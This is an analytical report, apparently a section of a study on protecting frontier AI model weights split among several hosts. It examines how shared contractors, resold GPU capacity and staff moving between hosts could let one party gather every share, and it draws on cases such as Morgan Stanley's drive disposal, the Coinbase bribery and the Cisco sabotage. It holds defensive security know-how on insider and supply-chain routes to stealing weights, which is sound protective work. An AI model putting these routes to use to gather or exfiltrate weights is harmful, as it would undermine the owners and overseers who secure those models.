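Official American guidance doesn't yet settle any of this. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a July draft from the US standards agency NIST, covers the computing equipment and leaves the site perimeter, the building and its staff to a separate effort. The gap matters because capable states and sophisticated insiders are among those likely to target the data centers behind frontier models, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) argues.

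The most thorough alternative is to remove almost everyone from the building. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, published on August 4, 2026, proposes sites built to run trained models while under attack from the most advanced states. The design separates the system into strictly isolated parts and uses data diodes, which let information pass in only one direction. In the slides *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer and Young (2026), a RAND researcher and a consultant, list similar choices for an AI data center, including minimal staff on site, restricted physical deliveries and software that doesn't change. They also accept intermittent service as a tradeoff.

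RAND says that developers could build such sites now with proven technology, but recommends them only for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because the restrictions would rule out many ordinary uses. They would also be poorly suited to holding a single share, because the design limits the outside connections that hosts need to compute together. A developer that could afford one might do better to keep the complete weights there. That would remove the need for independent hosts, but protecting the weights would then depend entirely on the security of one site.

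## Maintenance, security and staffing contractors that serve several hosts

Most hosts need more than a few people on site to run a data center, and many of the people they rely on work for outside firms. These firms supply technicians, guards and remote support, and they take away old drives. Two hosts in different cities, with different landlords, may therefore still share a contractor.

### Six trades and how close each comes to a share

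Facilities engineers maintain the power and cooling. They have to enter the building and sometimes the server room, but they don't need to open a server or log in to one. Guards have similar access, but they may also control the visitor log, so a guard could admit an accomplice without recording the visit. Neither trade normally gets a mark in the table of reach.

Server technicians can get access to a host's share of the weights unless encryption or a trusted execution environment (TEE) stops them. Staffing firms recruit many of these technicians. ManpowerGroup, one of the largest, describes a cloud provider that needed 500 technicians and engineers for 16 American data centers, but doesn't name it. Insight Global, another American staffing company, claims more than 700 supported sites worldwide on its web page *Mission-critical data centers, designed to perform*. It says it works for several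 kinds of host, with teams at both hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) and colocation operators. It also says it has deployed Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems, which run large AI models. The page is an advertisement, though, and supporting a site could mean anything from construction to server repair.

Field engineers from a server's manufacturer also open the machines, and they may connect a laptop or run diagnostic software, which can give them nearly as much access as an administrator. Two hosts that buy the same servers may have little choice about who repairs them under warranty. Remote support staff never enter the building but may log in with an administrator's powers. Disposal firms take away drives the host has finished with.

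| Trade | Usual grade of access | Mark for a share? | Evidence of one firm at several large hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilities engineers | Enters the building | No | Insight Global claims work for hyperscalers and colocation operators |
| Guards | Enters the building; may control doors | No, but can admit someone | Little public evidence |
| Server technicians | Touches the server | Yes, unless encryption or a TEE prevents it | Same claim by Insight Global |
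| Manufacturers' field engineers | Touches the server; sometimes logs in | Yes, with the same exception | Likely if hosts buy from one maker, but little public evidence |
| Remote support staff | Logs in as administrator | Yes, unless a TEE prevents it | Insight Global supplies Microsoft; other clients unclear |
| Disposal firms | Takes drives away | Yes, if the drives are unencrypted | Little public evidence |

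### Google's technicians and their employer

Press and labor-board records document one staffing chain unusually well. According to Data Center Dynamics, Shannon Wait worked every day for two years at Google's data center in Moncks Corner, South Carolina, but was never officially a Google employee. Wait worked for Modis, an IT staffing firm that belonged to the Swiss group Adecco. Google therefore relied on Modis for the technician and on Adecco for anything the two companies shared, such as management or personnel systems.

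A labor dispute made the chain public. In February 2021 the Alphabet Workers Union filed a charge with the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the US agency that handles such cases. Fortune (2021) reported the union's allegations that managers had forbidden staff to discuss their pay and had suspended Wait over a pro-union Facebook post. CWA, the parent union, says the charge named Modis, Adecco, Google and Google's owner, Alphabet.

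The union argued that Alphabet was a "joint employer," with enough control over the workers to be legally liable for their treatment. The case ended in a settlement, and a lawyer for Google and Alphabet signed the resulting notice to staff, according to BloombergQuint's *Google Promises Not to Muzzle Staff on Pay, Settling Labor Case*. But Silicon UK's *Google Loses Dispute Over Data Centre Working Conditions* reported that Google did not admit to being a joint employer.

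This argument was about labor law, but who employs a technician also matters to a model owner. If the host is not the employer, the contractor may be the one that checks the technician's background, decides where they work and first hears that they are unhappy.

The arrangement extended beyond one employee and one site. The NLRB's *Modis E&T LLC and Alphabet, Inc. and Google LLC* (2021) records a second charge at Moncks Corner, filed in December 2021, with settlement documents from July 2023. The Alphabet Workers Union has described Modis workers organizing at Google data centers across the country. Google says temporary staff make up about 3% of its extended workforce and independent contractors less than 0.5%, which implies that nearly all the rest work for vendors such as Modis.

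It is unclear whether Modis also supplied technicians to Google's rivals. *The 2nd-Tier Lives of Google Data Center Contractors* (Kramer, 2021) reported that Google and Modis made technicians quit every two years. This gave the technicians a reason to move to a rival cloud company, and their two years' experience with Google's servers made them obvious recruits.

A contractor's change of name can hide the fact that two hosts share it. Akkodis previously traded as Modis International and Ajilon, according to a document for British public-sector buyers (Akkodis, 2026). A model owner who found Modis on host A's old contractor list and Akkodis on host B's current one might count them as two firms.

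### Microsoft's digital escorts

In July 2025, ProPublica reported that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain the US Defense Department's computer systems. The department has citizenship requirements for people who handle its sensitive data, so Microsoft had US citizens with security clearances, known as digital escorts, supervise the engineers' work.

The escorts often lacked the technical knowledge to do this. Some were former soldiers with little coding experience, while the engineers they watched were far more skilled. Insight Global, the staffing company with the 700 sites, supplied some of the escorts. It told ProPublica that it tests candidates' technical skills in interviews and provides training.

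An escort with administrator access to a share would get a mark. An engineer whose commands the escort runs without understanding them should get one too, even if the engineer has no login. A skilled engineer with an unskilled escort can act almost alone, even though the arrangement looks like a two-person rule. The reporting concerned how exposed the department's data was to espionage, not a proven theft.

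A firm can have more than one line of work, as Insight Global does, so the owner should also check each firm across trades. If one company supplied remote support to host A and repair technicians to host B, its row would have marks under both hosts, even though no employee did both jobs.

Microsoft said it had disclosed the arrangement, which lasted about a decade, to the government. But the security plan ProPublica obtained did not mention foreign engineers or the company's operations in China, and former defense officials said they had never heard of digital escorts. A model owner has much less power as a customer than the Defense Department, so it can't assume that a host will volunteer where its support staff work or who supervises them.

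Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers for Defense Department systems soon after the first report. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then issued a warning and announced an audit. In September 2025, according to ProPublica, the Pentagon banned its cloud vendors from using personnel in China and required them to keep a digital record of maintenance by foreign engineers.

Microsoft declined to tell ProPublica whether engineers in other countries would take over the Defense Department work or whether it would keep using escorts. It had also used a similar arrangement in its Government Community Cloud, a service for other public bodies. Of these changes, the record-keeping rule may be the more useful model for split weights, because an owner could compare the records from each host.

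### How Morgan Stanley lost track of its drives

A share can also leave a host on a discarded drive. No case involving model weights is public, but a 2022 order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission shows how a customer can lose track of who is disposing of its equipment. *In the Matter of Morgan Stanley Smith Barney LLC* describes how the chain of contractors handling disposal changed without the firm noticing after it closed two data centers in 2016. Morgan Stanley's brokerage business settled without admitting or denying the findings and paid a $35 million penalty.

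Morgan Stanley had hired a moving company to remove about 4,900 devices and dispose of the data on them. The mover had no expertise in destroying data, but its contract named a specialist, which the order calls IT Corp A, to wipe and resell the devices. This worked for a short time. IT Corp A logged each device in a database that Morgan Stanley could have checked but did not.

Early in the project, the mover dropped IT Corp A and began selling drives to another firm, IT Corp B, without telling Morgan Stanley. IT Corp B could have wiped the drives, but nobody asked it to, and it understood that they had already been wiped. It resold them. In the paperwork it sent back, IT Corp B certified only that it had taken possession of the drives and the risk of losing them. The mover forwarded these papers, which carried IT Corp B's letterhead, as certificates of destruction, but Morgan Stanley didn't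 read them. The mover also billed for wiping that never took place.

Morgan Stanley learned of the problem in October 2017, when a consultant in Oklahoma wrote that he had bought some of its drives in an online auction and could read the data. By then the drives had passed through at least two firms. In 2021 Morgan Stanley recovered 14 more, 13 of which together held at least 140,000 pieces of customers' personal information. Most of the drives were still missing when the SEC issued its order.

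Some of the equipment spread each file across several drives, and reading the data required most of the drives in the right order. Morgan Stanley's policy therefore advised against moving several drives from one set together unless the transport was secure. The moving contractor took the cabinets away with all the drives still inside, and IT Corp B sold them that way. This is very close to the problem of split weights, because in both cases the data is protected only while the pieces stay apart. Spreading files across drives is much weaker than secret sharing, though, because a single drive may contain readable fragments.

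If hosts A and B used the same disposal firm, their old drives could end up in the same warehouse. Encryption would make this harmless, but the owner needs to know that the host turned it on. Morgan Stanley also lost 42 smaller devices from its branches. They had built-in encryption, but Morgan Stanley left it off until 2018, and even then it protected only new data because of a manufacturer's flaw.

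The firm missed all this in its reviews of the mover. The reviews recorded no significant subcontractors in 2016 or 2017 and lowered the mover's risk rating from "moderate" to "low."

### Bribed support agents at Coinbase

Morgan Stanley's contractors seem to have been careless or greedy, and nothing in the order suggests that they wanted the data. Elsewhere, criminals have paid contractors' staff to steal data. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, disclosed in May 2025 that criminals had bribed employees of its overseas customer-service contractors. The criminals used the agents' login credentials to copy customer records, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Coinbase Reveals Insider Bribery Scheme Led to Data Breach, Potential $400M Cost* (2025). Coinbase expected the incident to cost between $180 million and $400 million.

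TaskUs, a Texas contractor with support centers in India, told Fortune (2025) that two of its workers had illegally accessed a client's information. The company believed they had been recruited as part of a larger criminal campaign that also affected other contractors serving the same client.

This was customer data, and a support agent's login would not normally give access to anything comparable to a share. The case is relevant because the criminals appear to have chosen a target and then approached people at several of its contractors. Someone who wanted split weights could start by finding out which contractors work for more than one host.

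Fortune linked the agents' willingness to take bribes to their low wages. Data center technicians may be harder to bribe. Kramer found that Google's contract technicians loved the pay, though Data Center Dynamics reported that they earned far less, on short contracts and without basic benefits. But a thief would presumably offer much more for a share of a frontier model than for customer records.

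A lawsuit described by Fortune (2025) alleges that a TaskUs employee in Indore began stealing data in September 2024. TaskUs dismissed two workers in January 2025, less than a month after Coinbase discovered the theft. CryptoSlate's *Coinbase delayed revealing data breach that may cost up to $400M*, citing Reuters, reports that Coinbase waited until mid-May to tell customers and regulators. The breach affected at least 69,461 customers. If the lawsuit's starting date is correct, about eight months passed between the first theft and the announcement. If a model owner learned of a stolen share that late, the thief would have had eight months to collect the others.

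### How often contractors' staff are to blame

*Spotlight On* (Weiland, Moore and colleagues, 2010) examined more than 300 insider cases collected by Carnegie Mellon University's CERT program. It looked for cases involving "trusted business partners," defined as outside organizations or individuals hired to perform a service that requires authorized access. Contractors or temporary staff were responsible for 34 cases, and employees of companies that provided an outsourced service were responsible for 11. Together these make up at most 15% of the cases, and direct employees were responsible more often.

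The Software Engineering Institute's *Insider Threats Involving Supply Chain Risk* (2019), based on a later version of the collection, classified 20% of insiders as business partners and 73% as non-partners, with the status of 7% unknown. Of the partners, 59% worked for an organization that the victim had hired, compared with 24% in the 2010 study, though changes in definitions may explain part of the increase. The later figures cover only malicious insiders in the United States who were caught, mostly in cases that led to legal action, so they would not include a technician who copied a drive without anyone noticing.

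Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), the telecom company's annual study of data breaches, covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in the year to October 2025. Insiders were involved in 12% of them, but that includes honest mistakes. Deliberate misuse of access accounted for just under 4%, and the motive in 60% of those cases was convenience, such as emailing work files home. Breaches by business partners were "relatively uncommon."

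Verizon could count a technician from a staffing firm as either an insider or a partner, because it classes independent contractors as insiders and vendors as partners. It holds a partner responsible for a breach only if the partner initiated it. Verizon's much larger figure, that 48% of breaches involved a third party, is a different measure that includes flaws in a vendor's software, hacks of vendors that store customers' data, and attacks that pass through a vendor's connection or stolen credentials. Only the last of these resembles an intruder using a maintenance firm's access to reach several hosts.

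These studies suggest that deliberate theft by contractors is a small part of the overall problem, but researchers can't use them to estimate q, the chance that an attacker gets every share through a shared contractor. They would also need to know how many contractors had suitable access and never stole anything, and how many thefts from two clients happened through the same contractor. None of these figures includes a count of such thefts.

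### One firm with separate teams

A contractor that serves two hosts might offer to keep its teams apart. As an invented example, suppose two shares are enough to recover the weights, and a firm has 12 technicians who work at both A and B and three managers who can send anyone to either site. If each of the 15 has a one-in-1,000 chance per year of stealing the shares they can reach, the yearly chance of losing both shares is about 1.5%. If the firm instead assigns six technicians to A and six to B, only the managers can reach both hosts alone, and the chance falls to about 0.3%. Separate thefts by a technician on each team add less than 0.004%. In this example, separating the teams removes about four-fifths of the risk, and the managers account for almost all of the rest.

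The example leaves out intruders, who may not need help from any of these people. A dispatch system that covers both teams lists the sites, the equipment and the planned visits. An intruder could use it to book false repairs, as with stolen logins for a colocation portal, and could also add an accomplice to both teams. If the firm also runs one login system for remote support, a single stolen administrator account might give access to both hosts' servers.

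Separation also depends on the firm telling its clients about staffing changes. In one case from the 2019 CERT collection, a subcontractor dismissed a systems administrator on a Friday without telling the client, and the administrator attacked the client's network that weekend. In another, an overworked employee of a document-copying firm informally brought in a relative to help, and the relative posted a technology company's trade secrets online. The loss was about $25 million. A team list would not have shown the relative, because the firm didn't know about the arrangement.

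Hosts can reduce their dependence on the contractor by keeping their own lists of approved technicians, checking identity documents at the door and refusing last-minute substitutes. The contractor's manager could still choose whom to propose, but could not send in an unknown person overnight. For remote support, where the host sees only an account, each technician needs a separate login tied to a security key that the host issues and the contractor cannot reset.

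## Resold GPU capacity that hides a common operator

Some hosts don't run their own machines. Cloud companies rent GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, from one another and resell the capacity. A model owner could therefore sign contracts with three companies while a single company, the operator, ran the servers behind all three.

In that case the shares have only one real host, and splitting the weights adds very little protection. In the earlier example, three independent hosts each had a 5% yearly chance of theft, so the chance of losing all three shares in a year was one in 8,000. If a single break-in at a common operator exposed all three, that chance could be as high as one in 20.

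### Landlord, neocloud, large cloud and reseller

Neoclouds are cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs, often in buildings they lease. They compete with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, as Gerut (2026) notes in *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites ‘sold out’ capacity*, but they also supply some of them. Measured AI's newsletter survey *Neoclouds* (2026) describes the usual chain. A landlord, often a former bitcoin miner, has a building and a power supply. The neocloud leases the building for 10 to 15 years and fills it with GPUs, and a large technology company buys the computing. A reseller can then buy computing from the large company and sell it to someone else.

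One such chain starts in Ward County, Texas, on a site that Ionic Digital owns and where it mined bitcoin until late 2025. The neocloud Nscale leases the site, pays for maintenance and plans to install about 104,000 Nvidia GPUs there. Microsoft is the customer for the computing, with deliveries due to begin in the third quarter of 2026.

Suppose Microsoft sold some of this capacity to a reseller, which sold it to a model owner. The owner would deal only with the reseller, which might have contracts with Microsoft and the owner but no login to the servers. Nscale's administrators would maintain the machines and Microsoft's would probably run software on them, so both companies might be marked in the table of reach. Ionic, as the landlord, would normally have no login, though a landlord's technicians can sometimes open the servers. Nvidia guaranteed up to $860.3 million of Nscale's rent, but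 a guarantor has no access to the machines.

Knowing what kind of company a host is doesn't tell you who runs a particular server. Measured AI counts Crusoe among the neoclouds, but at Abilene, Texas, Crusoe built the campus, while Oracle supplies and installs the chips and runs the site on its cloud for OpenAI. Crusoe has also sold 92.3% of the venture that owns the campus to a real-estate investor. A model owner who gave every neocloud a mark would probably be wrong to give Crusoe one for Abilene.

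### What each kind of contract says about access

The type of contract is a better guide to who the operator is. A company can lease a building, rent bare machines (servers on which it installs its own software), or buy a managed service, in which the seller also runs the software. In white-label hosting, one company sells under its own name a service that another company runs.

| Arrangement | Who has administrator access | Who may hold only a contract |
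|---|---|---|
| Leased building | The tenant | The landlord |
| Bare machines | The customer, for the software; the operator, for the hardware and its built-in software | A reseller between them |
| Managed service | The operator, with limited access for the customer | A reseller between them |
| White-label hosting | The unnamed operator, and sometimes the seller | The seller, if it has no logins |

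Bare machines give the operator less access than a managed service does, but usually enough that the operator still belongs in the owner's table. CoreWeave, the largest of the neoclouds, rents out servers without a hypervisor, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. A hypervisor is a program that divides one computer among several users and can normally read all their memory, so its absence closes one route to a share. The operator of a bare machine can typically still restart it, update its built-in software and load a different system from outside. Somebody also has to administer the separate processors in CoreWeave's servers that keep different customers' traffic apart. CoreWeave's Mission Control software manages everything from single machines to the whole fleet. Staff with enough authority over such a system might be able to reach several customers' servers.

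The opposite arrangement is also possible, in which a company owns the data center but another company operates it. Under CoreWeave's Omni, launched in March 2026, the customer keeps the building and the hardware, while CoreWeave installs its cloud software there and runs it from day to day (CoreWeave documentation, 2026). If the customer were itself a cloud company, its own clients might see only its name. This is a possibility, not a known case, since CoreWeave presents Omni as a way to run a customer's data center and not as white-label hosting. But Constellation Research's *CoreWeave Q2 stronger than expected, touts backlog* quotes the company as seeing interest from "sovereign, enterprise, and cloud customers alike."

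### Three contracts that could lead to CoreWeave

Reuters' *CoreWeave to offer compute capacity in Google's new cloud deal with OpenAI* (June 2025) reported that CoreWeave would supply computing capacity to Google's cloud unit, which would resell it to OpenAI along with some of Google's own. OpenAI was already a direct customer of CoreWeave, with a five-year contract worth $11.9 billion and a second agreement worth up to $4 billion. It also owned a $350 million stake in CoreWeave. The report relied on unnamed sources, and all three companies declined to comment.

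Microsoft had been buying from CoreWeave for longer. Activant Capital, an investment firm, dates the two companies' first multibillion-dollar deal to mid-2023, when Microsoft's Azure cloud was short of GPUs.

Suppose a model owner gives one share each to CoreWeave, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure because they are separate companies that compete for customers. If Google and Microsoft both put their shares on machines that CoreWeave runs, CoreWeave has all three shares. PrivPy expects the growing number of competing clouds to make independent hosts easier to find, but doesn't consider that competitors might also supply each other.

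Public reports don't show whether such an overlap occurred, because they describe who bought capacity from whom, not which workloads ran on which machines. Google might have reserved CoreWeave's capacity for OpenAI, in which case no other Google customer would have used it.

There is also some evidence against an overlap at Microsoft. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft inks $33 billion in deals with 'neoclouds' like Nebius, CoreWeave* reported that Microsoft would use about 100,000 GPUs rented from Nebius for its own teams, freeing its own data centers for paying customers. If it treated CoreWeave's capacity the same way, an Azure customer's share would stay on Microsoft's machines. However, Microsoft could reverse this business decision without telling the customer.

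In an invented example of partial overlap, CoreWeave holds one of three shares under its own contract, and Google and Microsoft hold the other two. CoreWeave also supplies 10% of the capacity Google might use for this owner and 20% of the capacity Microsoft might use, and each company places its share at random within that capacity. If two shares are enough to recover the weights, CoreWeave needs only one more and has a 28% chance of getting it. If all three are necessary, the chance is 2%.

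But cloud providers move work between machines. If Google and Microsoft each choose a new machine at random every quarter, and the owner never replaces the shares, the chance that CoreWeave has held enough shares to reconstruct the weights at some point in the year rises to 73% if two shares are needed and 20% if three are needed. A single check on the first day would miss most of this risk.

### CoreWeave's size and its late-2026 customers

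CoreWeave matters here because so many possible hosts and model developers buy from it. According to its annual report, it had 10 data centers at the end of 2023, 32 at the end of 2024 and 43 at the end of 2025. It had 51 in the second quarter of 2026 (CoreWeave, 2026).

The company had 2,189 employees at the end of 2025, or about 51 per data center, including sales, software and finance staff. Some of its administrators probably look after many sites at once, and landlords or contractors probably do much of the on-site work. Either arrangement would give some people access to more than one site.

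In the same annual report, CoreWeave says that nine of the ten leading AI model providers use its cloud. An April 2026 announcement shows that Anthropic was the ninth. The count doesn't distinguish a developer that rents a small research cluster from one that serves its main product from CoreWeave's machines. Even so, a developer looking for hosts would probably find CoreWeave among its own suppliers before it asked anyone else about their suppliers.

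Microsoft accounted for about 62% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024, according to Reuters, and about 67% in 2025, according to Measured AI. CoreWeave's *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly filing, gives more recent figures but doesn't name the customers. "Customer A", probably Microsoft, provided 45% of revenue in the first quarter of 2026, down from 72% a year earlier, and "Customer B" provided 20%.

Customer A's percentage fell because other customers' spending grew faster. Its own spending rose from about $707 million to $935 million a quarter, while CoreWeave's total quarterly revenue more than doubled over that year, from $982 million to $2.078 billion. For a model owner, this is worse than continued dependence on Microsoft would have been, because each new large customer is another company that might be using CoreWeave to fulfill its contracts.

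Wheatley (2026), in *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat*, reported that CoreWeave's third-quarter revenue was $3.66 billion, up 168% from a year earlier. Global Data Center Hub's *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (2026) put the company's backlog of signed business at $132.5 billion. Measured AI counts roughly $22.4 billion in commitments from OpenAI alone.

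Anthropic's suppliers overlap in a similar way. In April 2026 CoreWeave announced a multi-year agreement to supply computing for Anthropic's Claude models, starting later that year. The Next Web's *CoreWeave signs multi-year Anthropic deal* (2026) reports that Anthropic had secured a large supply of Google's AI chips, called TPUs, three days before that announcement. Anthropic then announced up to five gigawatts of capacity from Amazon and said it was already using more than a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. If Anthropic wanted to split weights among three hosts, CoreWeave, Google and Amazon would be the obvious candidates, and one of them has reportedly bought capacity from another.

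Scarcity makes an overlap more likely and harder to undo. Gerut reported that CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, told analysts in August 2026 that near-term capacity was effectively sold out. A large cloud that needs the newest Nvidia chips quickly may have few suppliers to choose from. Customers are also committing more money in advance. According to Wheatley, Intrator expected prepayments from clients and money from hardware partners such as Nvidia to cover most of CoreWeave's capital needs in 2027. A host that had prepaid for several years would be reluctant to move its share of the weights if a model owner was worried about a shared operator.

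### Marketplaces and aggregators

Smaller customers often rent GPUs through a marketplace, a website that lists machines from many suppliers. The customer typically sees the chip, the price, the region and some measure of reliability. The listing may name the supplier or give only an account number or a general grade such as "secure data center." An aggregator chooses the supplier for the customer. If the customer asks for 64 GPUs in Europe for a month, the aggregator's software looks for the cheapest available match. The aggregator bills the customer whichever supplier it chose.

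Using three aggregators is therefore a poor way to find three operators. In another invented example, four suppliers provide 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the market, and each aggregator picks one at random in those proportions. At least two of the three shares end up with the same supplier 70% of the time, and all three end up together 10% of the time. Real aggregators would probably choose the same supplier more often than this, because they all search for the lowest price.

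The aggregator may also need a row in the table. It may have no lasting access if it only passes on a login that the customer then changes. But if it installs its own management program on every machine, it could reach all the shares that customers place through it, even when the shares are with different suppliers.

Capacity can also change hands after the first sale. CoreWeave's filing refers to capacity that customers have committed to buy but that CoreWeave has the right to resell. Nvidia has committed to buy $6.3 billion of CoreWeave's services through 2032, taking capacity that other customers don't, and has similar agreements with Lambda, another neocloud. Through these deals, a chipmaker can control the use of machines in several neoclouds, and the customer named in the original contract may not be the one who later uses a server.

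### Asking the host, and checking the address

A model owner's easiest option is a contract that requires each host to name every company that owns the servers for its share, operates them or can log in to them as an administrator, and to give notice before any of that changes. The owner could sue if a host's statements proved false, but the contract wouldn't prove them true. The host may also have signed a confidentiality agreement with its supplier. In the Google case, the public learned of the arrangement only from anonymous sources.

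Existing disclosures won't necessarily reveal a common operator. Many cloud companies publish lists of subcontractors that handle personal data, largely because of privacy laws, but these lists may omit subcontractors that handle only model weights, which aren't personal data. An owner with enough bargaining power could avoid this problem by requiring the host to keep its share on machines operated by the host's own staff. Microsoft and Google both have plenty of such machines.

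Site addresses are easy to compare and can show that hosts share a landlord. Public documents can sometimes help identify the operator too. For example, Measured AI identifies more than 50,000 GPUs at Core Scientific's site in Denton, Texas, as part of CoreWeave's fleet. If a host gave that address, the model's owner would have good reason to ask whether CoreWeave ran the servers.

Addresses don't reliably show whether two hosts share an operator, though. Oracle's machines for OpenAI and a planned Microsoft campus are both at Abilene, where Crusoe is the developer, but the two customers may have entirely different administrators. Two hosts could also give addresses a thousand miles apart that are both among CoreWeave's 51 data centers. With a product like Omni, the company named on the building's deeds would not be the operator.

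### Evidence from the network and the hardware

Internet addresses are registered in blocks, so an owner can look up which company registered the block containing a server's address. That company is often the server's operator, but a large cloud can use its own addresses on machines it rents from a neocloud, and the neocloud's name would then not appear in the registration.

Message travel times are harder to disguise. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if a message goes from one host's machine to another's and back in a tenth of a millisecond, the machines are within ten kilometers of each other. A host can add delay to seem farther away, but it can't seem closer than it is. The hosts already exchange huge numbers of messages to run the model, so the owner could collect these timings with very little extra work.

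A short network delay between two hosts shows only that their machines are close. The owner may have chosen nearby hosts deliberately, because distance slows secure multi-party computation. CoreWeave now offers private fiber links to other clouds, beginning with Google's, so two hosts with separate operators could also have a fast connection that the owner can't trace over the public internet. CoreWeave announced these links together with software for scheduling work across several clouds. An owner who used that software to manage shares at different hosts would need to find out whether CoreWeave could push updates to it, because CoreWeave might then be able to deploy code at hosts whose machines it doesn't run.

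Simultaneous downtime is another clue. If servers at A and B stop within the same minute, or both hosts announce maintenance for the same night, the hosts probably depend on something in common, which could be an operator, a landlord or just the local power grid.

Processors and GPUs often have unique identifiers, which an owner can record when it first installs a share. If the identifier later changes, the share has moved. A matching identifier at two hosts would prove that they were using the same machine, though a careful operator would have no reason to let that happen. The manufacturer may know who bought a chip, but the buyer may not be the company that runs it.

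The type of chip can be more informative than its number. CoreWeave describes a fleet of Nvidia GPUs with processors from AMD and Intel, so a share that runs on Amazon's Trainium chips or Google's TPUs is probably outside that fleet, at least while Amazon and Google keep those chips mostly in their own data centers. An owner could choose a different kind of chip for each share, but it would have to adapt the software for each one, and the slowest would limit the speed of the others.

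### Attestation and audit

Attestation, the signed report that a trusted execution environment (TEE) gives of its code, normally doesn't identify the company that operates the machine. Rezabek and colleagues built a system that comes closer by tying the report to a security chip that the cloud provider has certified. In a resale, however, the provider that certifies the chip might not run the server. If Google certified machines in a building that CoreWeave operated, the proof would identify Google rather than CoreWeave.

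Attestation is more useful for limiting what the operator can do. If the owner controls which code the TEE accepts, an ordinary administrator at a shared operator can no longer read the shares. Staff with special equipment still could, at any site the operator runs. Three shares in three TEEs under one operator are safer than three unprotected shares, but the owner is then relying on the chips for protection and hardly at all on having split the weights.

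An audit is the most direct way to find out whether hosts share an operator, provided the auditor can inspect the right company. A neocloud that supplies a large cloud is a fourth party, meaning that the model owner has no contract with it. The owner can inspect the neocloud only if the large cloud's agreement with the neocloud gives the owner that right. CoreWeave reports that it meets two common security standards, SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001. Such certificates are evidence that a company controls access to its systems, but they don't identify the other hosts that use those systems.

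The auditor should ask for a list of the accounts that can control each server from outside its operating system. Most servers contain a small management computer for this purpose, which works even when the customer has changed every other password. If the accounts on A's and B's management computers belong to the same company, A and B share that company as an operator, regardless of the sales contracts.

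An audit can also go out of date quickly. In Ward County, Microsoft may take over Nscale's lease within 30 days if Nscale becomes insolvent. Insolvency is a realistic concern in this industry. Wheatley reported that the yields on some of CoreWeave's bonds had recently passed 16%, a sign that investors see a real risk of default. A model owner who audits once a year could rely for most of that year on a description of an operator that no longer runs the site.

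## Staff who move between hosts, and how refreshing the shares limits what they carry

Even if three hosts share no operator, landlord or contractor, an employee can leave one to work for another. In an earlier example, a technician copied host A's share in March, moved to host B and copied its share in June. The model owner can make the first copy useless by changing the shares between March and June. But this does little about anything other than copies that departing employees take with them.

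### What a departing employee can keep

Someone who leaves a host may still have knowledge of its systems, a login that works, copied data, and friends who kept their access.

Nobody can memorize a share, because it consists of billions of random-looking numbers. But a former administrator may remember which backup server has the weakest protection. Some of what they know may also apply at their next employer, because hosts that compute together have to run compatible software.

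A former employee's working login can yield a share if the account had enough access to be marked in the table of reach. Whenever they use it, they get the share the host holds that day, so the login stays dangerous until the host closes the account. If they copied the share itself before leaving, closing the account comes too late.

A former employee of A who now works at B could get a friend still at A to copy its share, as a favor or for money. If any two shares are enough to recover the weights, the two of them form a risk group.

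### Sudhish Ramesh and Cisco's cloud

Sudhish Kasaba Ramesh was a software engineer at Cisco from August 2016 to April 2018. According to ITPro's *Former Cisco engineer gets 2-year prison sentence for Webex hack*, the job gave him access to the Amazon servers that ran Webex Teams, Cisco's video meeting and messaging service. On September 24, 2018, about five months after resigning, he entered those systems without permission and ran code from his own Google Cloud account that deleted 456 virtual machines.

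Ramesh admitted this when he pleaded guilty on August 26, 2020 (U.S. Attorney's Office, *San Jose Man Pleads Guilty To Damaging Cisco’s Network*). The deletion shut down more than 16,000 accounts for up to two weeks. Cisco spent about $1.4 million in staff time on repairs and refunded customers over $1 million. A federal judge sentenced Ramesh to two years in prison and a $15,000 fine on December 9, 2020 (U.S. Attorney's Office, *San Jose Man Sentenced To Two Years Imprisonment For Damaging Cisco’s Network*).

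Neither announcement explains how Ramesh could still get in. Cisco may have forgotten to close an account, or he may have kept an access key that belonged to a program rather than a person. A host that closes only personal accounts would leave such a key working.

The prosecutors said the intrusion compromised no customer data, so this was sabotage rather than theft. Permission to delete a machine doesn't always include permission to read its disk, though many administrators have both. If Ramesh's access had extended to a share, refreshing the shares over the summer would not have helped, because he would have found the new one in September.

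Ramesh had also never worked for Amazon in this role, so Amazon could not have stopped him by closing the accounts of its own departing employees. If a host rents servers from a cloud company, the owner therefore needs to ask how both companies remove access when someone leaves.

The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Disgruntled Cloud Engineer Sentenced to Two Years in Prison* (2023) describes another cloud engineer, Miklos Daniel Brody, who damaged a company's network after it fired him.

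### What Paige Thompson's job at Amazon contributed

In 2019, Paige Thompson, a former Amazon engineer, stole the personal information of more than 100 million people from the bank Capital One, which stored it on Amazon's cloud. According to the court record, Thompson did not use access left over from the Amazon job.

Thompson had been a systems engineer on S3, the Amazon service that held the bank's data. The hacking began more than two years after that job ended, according to the federal appeals court's opinion, excerpted in Libertarian Guide's *Ninth Circuit Reverses Probation Sentence for Transgender Hacker*. Thompson used a script to scan millions of publicly available internet addresses for vulnerable customer accounts. When it found one, she queried the account for security credentials, logged in with them and downloaded the customer's stored files if the credentials allowed it. She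 collected credentials from at least 200 organizations and data from at least 30.

A jury convicted Thompson in June 2022 of wire fraud and of accessing and damaging protected computers, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Seattle tech worker convicted of wire fraud and computer intrusions*. It acquitted her of identity theft and access device fraud. That October, the judge sentenced her to time served and five years of probation. The appeals court threw out the sentence as too light. CyberScoop's *Court reimposes original sentence for Capital One hacker* reported that in 2025 the same judge again imposed time served, with five years of supervised release, three of them in home confinement.

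So Thompson did not get the login from the old job or copy the stolen data while working there. An Amazon spokesman quoted in Financial Advisor's *Former AWS Worker Is Accused In Cloud Hack Of Capital One* said the breach required no insider knowledge. Amazon had an interest in saying this, but it fits the court's description of a scan that anyone could have run from outside.

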